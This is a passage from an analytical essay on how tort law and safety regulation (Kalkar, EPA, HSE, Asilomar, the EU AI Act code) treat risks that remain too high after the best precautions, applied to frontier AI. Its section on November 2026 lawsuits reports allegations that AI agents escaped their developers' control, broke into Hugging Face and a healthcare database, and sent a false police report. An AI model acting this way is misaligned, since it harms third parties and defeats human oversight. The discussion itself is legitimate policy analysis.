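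Strict liability leaves the valuation to the developer, which knows more about its own prospects. American courts already impose it for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. The American Law Institute's influential *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors for identifying such activities, including whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. In a shortfall, it cannot. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a case about a chemical that leaked from a railway car near Chicago, Judge Richard Posner explained that strict liability encourages people to move, change or reduce an activity, "perhaps to the vanishing point", when more care would be futile. He refused to impose it in that case because ordinary care could have prevented the leak.

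The last row of the table shows the main weakness of this approach. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so one with $500 billion treats a $10 trillion disaster as a $500 billion one. With these numbers, strict liability deters only a developer that could pay more than $6 trillion. A catastrophe might also leave no working courts in which to sue. Lawmakers sometimes cap liability deliberately. Kierans and colleagues note that the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does this for nuclear accidents, without reducing the harm an accident could do.

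Strict liability can also deter projects that are worth building. If the model were worth $1.5 billion to the world but the developer could collect only $600 million of that, the developer would still not build it, and everyone else would lose a useful product. Even when strict liability works perfectly, it puts a price on the risk without forbidding it, so a developer that could earn $1.2 billion would accept the same risk and be prepared to pay for the harm.

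### Products with no safer design

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) sets out the main American test for defective design. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the product's foreseeable risk and omitting that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. An injured person who cannot point to such an alternative normally loses. When the best known safety measures fall short, the best-designed model might therefore pass this test however large its remaining risk.

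The *Restatement*'s commentary leaves room for an exception. Some courts have suggested that a design can be so manifestly unreasonable, with so little use and so much danger, that the maker is liable even if no safer design exists. The commentary's examples include an exploding cigar and a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure a child. Whether the gun has a safer alternative depends on how the product is described. If it is a toy gun, one with soft pellets is an obvious alternative, but if it is a toy gun with realistic hard pellets, there may be none. Whether a weaker AI model counts as a safer design also depends on how the product is described.

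The New Jersey Supreme Court took the exception furthest in *O'Brien v. Muskin Corporation* (1983). A young man dived into an above-ground swimming pool about three and a half feet deep. His hands slid apart on the wet vinyl bottom and he hit his head. His expert said that rubber latex, used in some in-ground pools, was less slippery, but knew of no above-ground pool that had it. The court held that a jury could find the pool defective because its risks outweighed its usefulness, even if no one knew another way to make the bottom. A manufacturer whose product fails this comparison can avoid liability only if it stops selling the product.

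Critics objected that this let juries in effect abolish whole categories of ordinary goods, and New Jersey's legislature soon narrowed the rule. Under a 1987 statute, a maker is generally not liable for a design if no practical and feasible alternative existed. A maker loses that protection only if a judge finds by clear and convincing evidence that the product is egregiously unsafe, that it has little or no usefulness, and that it either poses a danger ordinary users cannot be expected to know about or threatens people other than its users. A frontier model could easily meet the last condition, since a released pathogen would threaten people who had never used the model. But a plaintiff would find it very hard to prove that a model millions of people use for their work has little or no usefulness.

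### Known dangers that no one can remove

Under European law, a maker is liable, even without fault, if its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The 1985 Product Liability Directive softened this with a "development-risks" defence. A producer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product into circulation did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Developers whose models behave in new and poorly understood ways might hope to use this defence.

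*A v National Blood Authority* (2001) held that the defence does not cover a known danger, even if nobody can remove it. Over a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions in England and Wales. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The authority argued that it could not avoid the danger and had to keep supplying hospitals. Mr Justice Burton ruled that the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and that whether the authority could have avoided the infection was irrelevant. The defence protects a producer from liability for defects that nobody could discover. Once a producer knows that a defect exists, it supplies the product at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which items are defective.

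A developer that knows its models sometimes evade their safeguards, but cannot predict when, is in a similar position. The judgment required the authority to compensate people but did not order it to stop transfusions. Stopping them would have killed patients. English judges have since moved away from part of its reasoning. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) and *Gee v DePuy* (2018), two cases about artificial hips, the High Court held that whether a producer could have avoided a risk may sometimes matter in judging what safety people can expect.

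Germany's Federal Court of Justice came closer to a duty to abstain in June 2009. A driver claimed that his car's side airbags had gone off without a collision, injuring an artery in his neck and causing a stroke. The court agreed that the development-risks defence covers only dangers that nobody could recognise, not recognised dangers that nobody could prevent. It said that when no design measure can remove a danger, the manufacturer must weigh the kind and extent of the risks, their probability and the product's benefits, and decide whether it may put the product on the market at all. If it may, it usually has to warn buyers. The court sent the case back to the lower court without ruling that the airbags should not have been sold.

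Of these rulings, this one states most clearly that a manufacturer that has done its best (found M\*, in the earlier notation) must still ask whether R(M\*) is acceptable. The court gave no figure for L, but it named the considerations that determine it.

The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It keeps the development-risks defence, but a manufacturer must now show that no one could have discovered the defect when the product reached the market or at any later time while the product remained under its control. If a developer keeps updating a model on its own servers, that control can last as long as the service does, so a flaw that researchers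 find in March can defeat the defence for harm that occurs in May.

The test of knowledge is objective, so a developer gains nothing by not looking for problems. A developer that has recorded an unacceptable risk in its own safety case has nearly proved that the defect was discoverable. Member states may keep existing rules that deny the defence, and may add new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies them. The directive still requires a claimant to show that the product was defective and caused a recognised kind of damage, and it does little about a training run outside Europe that causes harm before any release.

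### What legal scholars make of this for AI

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a RAND primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concludes that developers already face considerable exposure to liability under existing American law. Neglecting the industry's leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing and strong protection against misuse, may greatly increase that exposure. The primer also stresses that the law is uncertain, especially about harm that other people do with a model. Its advice about safety practices fits the *Hooper* line of cases, in which defendants are most likely to lose if they omitted a precaution that others had shown to be possible.

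Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is more concerned with the danger that remains after a developer has taken those steps. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that negligence claims will often fail because nobody yet knows how to make advanced systems reliably safe, so an injured person may be unable to name a precaution the developer missed. He wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

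For losses too large for anyone to pay or insure, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could have turned out much worse. In the earlier example, the developer with $500 billion ignores $950 million of the $1 billion expected loss. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that the same weakness first causes a smaller accident that does $100 million in damage. If a court would add $95 billion in punitive damages in that smaller case, the developer's expected liability would rise by the missing $950 million, which would give it reason not to build.

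The award would be 950 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, though in an earlier case it had let courts consider the harm the defendant's conduct might have caused. Weil's proposal also works only if a smaller accident happens first and a court can estimate the risk of a catastrophe. He also recommends compulsory insurance, which would make the developer pay for some of the risk before any accident.

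### Two suits from November 2026

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation, that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" the protections of its public models when experimenting with and training new ones. The state calls the attack foreseeable because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored signs that agents had already escaped.

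California alleges poor care under its Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants orders to end the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, the return of money, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI allegedly acknowledged more than 80 losses of control. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count very differently. The orders and the surrender of profits could matter far more. But OpenAI could comply with the orders by building a better test environment, and these claims don't require a court to decide what happens if no test environment is good enough.

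*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and who listed stronger safeguards and published reports among the company's responses. As a defense based on industry custom, this reply fails under *The T. J. Hooper*. As evidence that nobody yet has a remedy, it might answer a charge of careless design, but it would also raise the question in *Latimer* of whether a prudent company would have carried on.

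Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, also in San Francisco. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs, opens with the July attack and alleges that agents also got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

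EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the nonprofits' request to bar the defendant companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing, and from letting AI conduct or direct research towards such systems on its own. Such an order would restrict systems by capability rather than risk. It would forbid a more capable model even if it were demonstrably safer, and it would let the companies keep today's models in service no matter how dangerous they proved to be.

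Other plaintiffs have asked for conditions instead. Florida's June suit against OpenAI includes claims of negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the state asked a judge to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. Eight more states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). That order would impose an adequacy standard, under which OpenAI could not develop such a model if no one knew how to align it.

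The nonprofits must overcome several obstacles before a judge considers any of this. A private party can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has itself lost money or property. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that kind of diversion as sufficient in a dispute between a doctors' association and an insurer. The factual case is harder to make. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems substantial but the case for this particular injunction much more difficult. He objects that the complaint tends to treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as an inability to control them.

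Public nuisance law is better suited to deciding whether a company must abstain. California courts ask whether an interference is substantial and unreasonable, and they judge reasonableness partly by weighing the gravity of the harm against the social usefulness of the conduct. That comparison covers the activity itself, so a judge could in principle weigh the $1 billion expected loss in the earlier example against the $600 million benefit, which would probably never happen in a negligence trial. In a real case, the judge would have to make the comparison for five companies at once, using heavily disputed numbers, and might also hear the argument that developers outside the court's jurisdiction would build the same systems anyway.

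A finding of liability would not guarantee a halt either. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), players at a village ground in County Durham kept hitting cricket balls into the gardens of new houses. Two of the three judges in England's Court of Appeal held the club liable in negligence and nuisance, but a different majority of two refused an injunction to stop the cricket. The neighbours received £400 for past and future damage. Courts can award damages instead of an injunction when money will repair the harm, as it can with broken roof tiles. The nonprofits' argument for an injunction depends on harm that no one could pay for afterwards.

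## Regulation that sets both a best-technology duty and a safety limit

Peter Marburger, a German law professor, thought liability law was not enough for dangerous technology, because lawsuits usually come after someone has been hurt and usually end in a payment. In *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (1981), he pointed out that paying compensation is often cheaper than preventing damage, so a company that only compares costs will stop improving its product too early. Liability law also puts a monetary value on lives, which he accepted for compensating harm already done but not for deciding how much harm to prevent.

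Many countries therefore require a licence for the most dangerous activities, or allow officials to close them down. Some of these regimes have both a best-available standard and an adequacy standard, so their courts and officials have had to decide what happens when a company meets the best-available standard but the danger is still too great.

### The Kalkar decision

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the clearest answer. In December 1972 the authorities issued a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor meant to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. A local court rejected his claim, but the appeal judges in Münster thought that parliament should have set more specific rules for such a hazardous technology. OVG Muenster's *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy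 Act* (1977) held that the licensing provision violated the constitution insofar as it covered fast breeders. The question then went to the Federal Constitutional Court.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld a provision that allowed a licence only if the applicant had taken every precaution against damage that was necessary given the state of science and technology. The judges approved of the open wording because rigid rules would soon fall behind the technology and make people less safe. To explain what the wording required, they compared it with two weaker formulas in German safety law.

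| Legal standard | What officials look for | If science calls for a protection that nobody can yet build |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | What most practitioners accept | The applicant may proceed without it |
| State of the art | The most advanced workable solutions, even if few companies use them | The applicant may proceed without it |
| State of science and technology | What the latest scientific knowledge considers necessary | The authority must refuse the licence |

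Under the lowest standard, officials only have to find out what the trade does. Following that kind of custom did not protect the tug owner from liability in *The T. J. Hooper*. "State of the art" is close to the best-available standard. A solution can be state of the art without being in general use, but Marburger explains that tests must have shown it to be practicable.

The Atomic Energy Act uses the highest standard. It applies the adequacy standard even when technology falls short. If engineers cannot yet achieve the necessary precaution, the authority may not grant the licence, because the precaution required is "not limited by what is technically feasible at present". The Constitutional Court took this decisive passage from a 1972 judgment of the Federal Administrative Court on another reactor. Ernst Benda, then president of the Constitutional Court, quotes it in full in *Technische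 Risiken und Recht* (Benda, Joschek and colleagues, 1981), a volume of lectures.

The judges set L above zero, saying that a demand for absolute certainty would misjudge the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any state approval of technology. Under their standard of "practical reason", science and technology must make damage "practically excluded". Any uncertainty beyond that point is inescapable, and all citizens have to bear it. German lawyers call this remainder *Restrisiko* ("residual risk"). The term is narrower than R(M) because it covers only risk small enough that the public must accept it, so a developer that calls a 2% chance of catastrophe "residual risk" has not shown that it meets this condition.

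The court said that the acceptable probability of an accident falls as its consequences become more serious. It gave no numbers, but one simple way to apply this is to hold probability times damage constant, since Benda and Marburger both define risk as that product. A regulator that accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 100 people would then accept only a 1 in 10 million chance of one that kills a million. The 1% limit in the earlier examples was the same however severe the accident. Marburger observed that whether danger begins at a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 per plant, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million is a value judgement that no measurement can settle.

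German radiation rules of the period explicitly imposed both duties. Benda describes dose limits based on 30 millirem a year, about a tenth of what people receive from natural sources, and a separate duty to minimise exposure. An operator had to keep reducing exposure even below the limit, and could not excuse exceeding the limit by showing that no one could have reduced exposure further.

In the Kalkar decision, the judges reviewed a statute, not the reactor's safety, and construction continued. According to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the project, the builders finished the plant in 1985 but never obtained permission to start it, because the governing party in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia wanted to abandon nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991 for political reasons. The case therefore establishes the legal rule, but it is not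 an example of officials refusing a licence because they found the best known protection too weak.

### Vinyl chloride and benzene

An American court reached a similar rule in a dispute over factory emissions of vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit hazardous pollutants to a level that provided "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Vinyl chloride causes cancer, and scientists knew of no dose that was certainly harmless. The EPA estimated that each year of exposure would cause up to twenty cancers among the 4.6 million people living around plants with uncontrolled emissions. In 1976 it required the best available control technology, which would cut emissions by 95% and the upper estimate to about one cancer a year, but it never said whether that level was safe.

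The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that if no dose is known to be harmless, the law required zero emissions. The EPA replied that the best technology was sufficient whenever going further would close an industry at a cost grossly out of proportion to the remaining risk. In the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), Judge Robert Bork rejected both positions and set out a procedure with two steps:

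1. The EPA decides what level of emissions is safe, looking only at the risk to health. "Safe" does not mean free of risk, since people accept the risks of driving and of breathing city air. But the agency may not consider cost or technology at this point, and if it finds no level acceptable it must set the limit at zero.
2. The EPA adds the ample margin by going below the safe level. It may now take account of uncertainty, cost and what technology can achieve.

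Technology can therefore make the final limit stricter but never looser. In court, the judges asked the EPA's lawyer about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. He answered that the agency could permit 99 parts per million if that was the lowest feasible level and the cost of going lower was grossly disproportionate. The court thought harm at 99 was almost certain too, and concluded that the agency had substituted feasibility for health.

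The EPA then had to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Benzene was the first cancer-causing chemical it regulated after the ruling, and Travis (1988) reports that the agency initially proposed four different values. Its final rule of 1989 presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person was acceptable. In the second step, the EPA aimed to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, taking cost into account. The agency can depart from the 1 in 10,000 benchmark because it also considers, among other things, how many people are exposed and how reliable the estimates are.

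In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to begin with technology standards instead. Existing plants in large industries must at least match the average performance of the best 12%. Within eight years of setting a standard, the EPA must review the remaining risk and tighten the rules if they do not provide an ample margin of safety. This brings known measures into use quickly, while people still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. But the EPA missed many of the deadlines for these reviews, and environmental groups had to sue to enforce them. In the meantime, people living near chemical plants remained exposed to the excess risk. If a hazard could do its worst damage within months, a safety review eight years later would come too late.

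### Adequate protection at nuclear plants

Also in the summer of 1987, the D.C. Circuit decided *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The Atomic Energy Act requires the commission to ensure "adequate protection" of the public. A 1985 rule allowed it to demand improvements to existing plants only if the added safety justified the expense. The court struck the rule down because its wording let the commission consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The court said the commission must ensure adequate protection whatever the cost and may weigh costs and benefits only for improvements beyond that level.

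A plant that cannot afford adequate protection must therefore close, even if it has made every safety improvement whose benefits justify the cost. But the court did not say how much protection is adequate. When the commission rewrote its rule, the Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, arguing that the term still had no objective definition. The court upheld the new rule in 1989 and allowed the commission to judge adequacy case by case. An adequacy standard can be binding without a published number, but outsiders then find it hard to tell whether the regulator has applied the standard or lowered it.

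### Practicable but intolerable

British safety law starts by comparing a risk with the burden of preventing it. *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) concerned a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed on him at a spot without supports, though part of the road had them. The mine owner had a duty to keep the road safe so far as was "reasonably practicable". In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith said that this meant less than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and was excused only if these were grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this.

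Parliament made reasonable practicability the general test in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The test sets no upper limit on risk, so the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, added one. It published this approach for nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

| Yearly risk of death for one person | Worker | Member of the public |
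|---|---|---|
| Intolerable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Between the two levels, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. Above the upper level, the HSE regards an activity as unacceptable whatever its benefits, and the operator must reduce the risk or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to continue. The levels are HSE guidelines, not statute, and the HSE does not apply them mechanically.

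A hypothetical chemical store shows how a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still intolerable. Thirty people live next to the store, and after every ordinary precaution each has a 1 in 4,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. The only other known measure is to bury the tanks, which would cost £90 million and halve the risk to 1 in 8,000. Over the store's remaining 25 years, burial would save an expected 30 × 25 × (1/4,000 − 1/8,000), or about 0.09 lives. At £2 million per life, roughly the value that British officials use, the benefit is about £190,000. Even if the company had to spend ten times the benefit, it would have to spend only £1.9 million. The cost of burial is therefore grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the risk is already as low as reasonably practicable.

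The 1 in 4,000 risk is also two and a half times the public limit of 1 in 10,000. Burying the tanks, whatever the cost, would only reduce the risk to 1 in 8,000, which is still above the limit. The company is in a shortfall, and unless there is an exceptional reason to continue, it has to close the store or stop exposing the neighbours, for example by buying their houses. If the same 1 in 4,000 risk fell on the store's employees, it would be within their limit of 1 in 1,000 and the store could stay open.

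The British and American figures of 1 in 10,000 cover different periods. The EPA's benchmark is for a lifetime, which the agency takes to be 70 years, so it amounts to about 1 in 700,000 per year. The HSE's limit for the public is 1 in 10,000 per year, about seventy times higher. Part of the gap arises because the EPA's figure concerns cancers at a level the agency presumes acceptable, while the HSE's concerns deaths at the edge of what is tolerable. Travis notes that the EPA's administrator thought acceptable-risk levels from the Clean Air Act had little value for decisions under other statutes, though Travis hoped that a common method could set them. Anyone who proposes to borrow a limit for AI would have to say which of these risks AI resembles.

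### Asilomar

Scientists have also applied an adequacy standard to their own research. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

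They matched precautions to danger. Experiments with little risk needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed cabinets, controlled air flow, and bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. This allowed most of the postponed work to go ahead. But the final statement said that some experiments "ought not to be done with presently available containment facilities". These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

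A laboratory with the best containment of 1975 was therefore not allowed to do these experiments, however carefully it followed the rules. The participants made this judgement without a measured probability of harm. They set no end date for the ban, which would lapse when containment became good enough. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made the recommendations conditions of its research grants, and it began to relax them within a few years. Containment had improved by then, but the main reason was growing evidence that the original fears were exaggerated. Further research into a danger can therefore end a shortfall, provided the research does not require the forbidden experiment.

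### Who must prove what

In 1970 the US Senate passed a version of the Clean Air Act that would have banned any emission of a hazardous pollutant unless evidence at a hearing showed that it was harmless. Nobody could have produced that evidence for a substance with no known safe dose. The EPA later calculated that requiring zero emissions of such substances would end coal-fired and nuclear power, steelmaking and oil refining, among other things. Congress had dropped the provision from the final law, and the D.C. Circuit inferred from this that uncertainty alone did not oblige the EPA to ban emissions.

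American workplace law went further in favour of industry by putting the burden of proof on the regulator. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court set aside a stricter exposure limit because the government had not shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk.

British and nuclear regulators usually put the burden of proof on the operator. Under the 1974 Act, an employer accused of doing too little must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In March 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered five American reactors to shut down after learning of an error in the method used to calculate how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. The commission acted because it no longer had reason to believe the pipes would hold, although nobody had shown that they would fail. The owners had to repeat the analysis, and strengthen supports where necessary, before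 restarting.

Under German law, who bears the burden of uncertainty depends on the kind of doubt. Marburger says that officials must consider a lone dissenter's findings as well as the prevailing view, but only knowledge that has survived testing. Doubts backed by evidence therefore count against the applicant, while the public bears the risk from doubts that nobody can formulate or investigate. Neighbours who sue also face a burden, because judges may not replace the executive's assessment of a scientific dispute with their own. The Federal Administrative Court held this in a 1985 ruling on a planned reactor at Wyhl, according to a legal brief published by IPPNW, a physicians' organisation that opposes nuclear power.

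This division is useful for AI. The developer in the earlier example thought there was a 20% chance that attackers could get round its safeguards. That doubt is specific and testers can investigate it, so on the German approach the developer must resolve it before proceeding. The possibility that a model might fail in a way nobody has imagined looks more like *Restrisiko*, but developers should not be too quick to classify it that way. If each new generation of models has surprised its makers, there is evidence that later ones will too, even if nobody can say how.

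A regulator can also deal with uncertainty by requiring a safety margin. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that the EPA estimated the effects of low doses by extrapolating in a straight line from high doses, a method that shows some risk at every dose whether or not there is any. The court therefore let the agency set a limit below the level it had judged safe. Similarly, if an AI developer's risk limit were 1% and its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, it might have to show an estimated risk of 0.3%.

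### Objections to limits that ignore benefits

Marburger accepted that a state must not allow a new technology while its risks are insufficiently controllable, and that cost is irrelevant where there is clear danger. But he doubted that cost could be irrelevant in every case, because an economy has limited resources and very strict safety demands can make an activity impossible. That may be welcome if society can easily do without the activity, but if society needs it, as it needs a sufficient supply of energy, the demands may endanger the people they are meant to protect. He concluded that regulators must also take into account the risk of going without the activity.

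Suppose a reactor is expected to cause 0.2 deaths a year, and the limit is 0.1. The regulator closes it, and the electricity comes instead from a coal plant whose smoke kills twenty people a year. The limit has led to 19.8 more deaths a year. An equal limit on coal would prevent this mistake, but it wouldn't settle where the electricity should come from. A developer could make a similar argument if withholding a model left hospitals or power grids exposed to attacks the model would have helped stop. The developer would need evidence about those attacks, just as the regulator would need to know about the coal plant.

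Another criticism, from Marburger, is that the Kalkar wording, taken literally, creates a duty with no end. It requires the best possible precaution, limited only by human knowledge, and engineers can always make a plant a little safer if money is no object. Benda reports a similar complaint from the lawyer Rudolf Lukes, that scientists can always call for more protection, including protection that nobody could afford or build. Benda thought that officials might consider cost when deciding which small risks to leave to the public, but he insisted that technical feasibility must not determine where the limit lies. This is the part of the rule that matters when the best technology falls short of the limit.

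Strict limits can also discourage regulators from acting. Marchant and Brownell (1989) wrote in *Vinyl Chloride* that few provisions in environmental law had caused as much confusion and disagreement as the one on hazardous air pollutants. By 1986, sixteen years after Congress passed it, the EPA had listed only eight substances. An agency that believes listing a substance might close an industry has good reason to delay, and people then breathe pollutants that a milder law would have controlled.

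Supporters of cost-blind limits can answer that the legislature weighs the benefits earlier, when it decides whether to allow the technology. The German Federal Constitutional Court held that only parliament could decide whether the country should use nuclear power, and that parliament bore the political responsibility for the consequences. Parliament chose to allow it, then set a safety condition that licensing officials could not relax to make electricity cheaper. The court added that lawmakers might have to reconsider if unexpected developments undermined their original decision.

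Parliament did reconsider after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, and accelerated Germany's exit from nuclear power, though nobody had found new dangers in German plants. The same court largely upheld the law but found that it unfairly deprived some owners of electricity output promised to them in 2002 (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2016). *Ist der Atomausstieg verfassungswidrig* (2018), a leaflet by the pro-nuclear group Nuklearia, quotes the Kalkar passage on practical reason and accuses lawmakers of arbitrarily abandoning it. But the passage sets the minimum protection that a licence requires, and does not oblige a country to accept every risk that a licensing official could lawfully approve.

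### How well the comparison fits frontier AI

Regulators of chemicals and reactors have more to measure than regulators of AI. The EPA could count the people living near plastics factories, sample the air and study cancers caused by higher doses. But its estimate for vinyl chloride ranged from less than one to twenty cancers a year, and a prototype fast breeder had no long operating record. These authorities still set standards, but the uncertainty affected which kind they could use. A numerical limit of 1 in 10,000 means little if a developer's estimates of the same risk differ a thousandfold. A test such as "practically excluded", or the judgement the scientists made at Asilomar, is easier to apply, although it gives more discretion to whoever applies it.

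Some AI risks would fail all of these standards if developers' own estimates were even roughly correct. If there were a 1% chance of a catastrophe within one year that kills everyone, each person would have a 1 in 100 chance of dying from it, which is ten times the HSE's limit for workers and a hundred times its limit for the public. If the catastrophe would instead kill one person in a thousand, each person's risk would be 1 in 100,000, which is within the tolerable range. But the HSE also proposed that an accident killing fifty or more people at once is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. Even this smaller catastrophe would be fifty times as likely as that, and it would kill about eight million people. So the 1% limit in the earlier examples is very lenient by the standards of other industries.

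These regimes also have a regulator that can inspect a plant and close it. At Asilomar, researchers judged their own field, and critics complained that they had left the public out. But the National Institutes of Health soon began to enforce the participants' rules and could withdraw a laboratory's funding. An AI developer that estimates its own risk, sets its own limit and profits from proceeding has a greater conflict of interest than any applicant for a reactor licence.

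The biggest difference is how much safer people are when one operator stops. If a plastics factory closes and a foreign one takes over its production, the first factory's neighbours are still safer, because the gas harms those nearby. Germany removed the risk from its own reactors by closing them, even though France kept reactors running across the border. A worldwide AI catastrophe could kill the same people whichever company caused it, so one company's closure protects them less if another soon builds the same system. Asilomar is the closest case, since an escaped microbe could also cross borders. Its organisers invited scientists from many countries, including the Soviet Union, whose government was secretly starting a programme at about that time to make biological weapons with the new techniques.

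## What AI laws require when risk stays above the acceptable level

Under German law, a reactor cannot be licensed if the best available protection is inadequate. Of the European and American laws on frontier AI, only the European Union's comes close to that rule. Its instruction not to proceed is in a code of practice that developers may decline to sign. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. In both states, whether a developer must stop when its safety measures are inadequate depends on its own framework.

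### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do harm across the EU. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who drafted the detailed safety rules assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

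CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The evaluations must reflect the state of the art. But Article 55 doesn't set a level at which the remaining risk is too high, or specify what a provider must do if its mitigations fail.

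The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills that gap for companies that sign it. The European Commission (2025) says providers can rely on the chapter to comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that do not sign, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

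The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", so matching the rest of the industry is not enough. Under the chapter, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. In the earlier case, where ordinary mitigations left a risk of 0.8% and the best ones left 0.2%, a signatory would struggle to justify the ordinary ones because they don't rule out the risk, though the word "often" leaves it some room to argue.

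The chapter also contains an adequacy standard. In Commitment 4, which Zacherl (2025) reproduces in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition, signatories promise to specify what risk is acceptable, judge the model against those criteria and decide whether to proceed. The detailed measures amount to four steps:

1. The developer defines risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached.
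2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justifies that method.
3. It applies the criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for gains in capability after the tests, for tests that fail to bring out everything the model can do, and for people or the model itself getting round the mitigations. The chapter gives no figure for it.
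4. It proceeds with development, release or use only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first make them acceptable, by withholding, restricting or recalling the model as necessary, adding mitigations, and then repeating the assessment.

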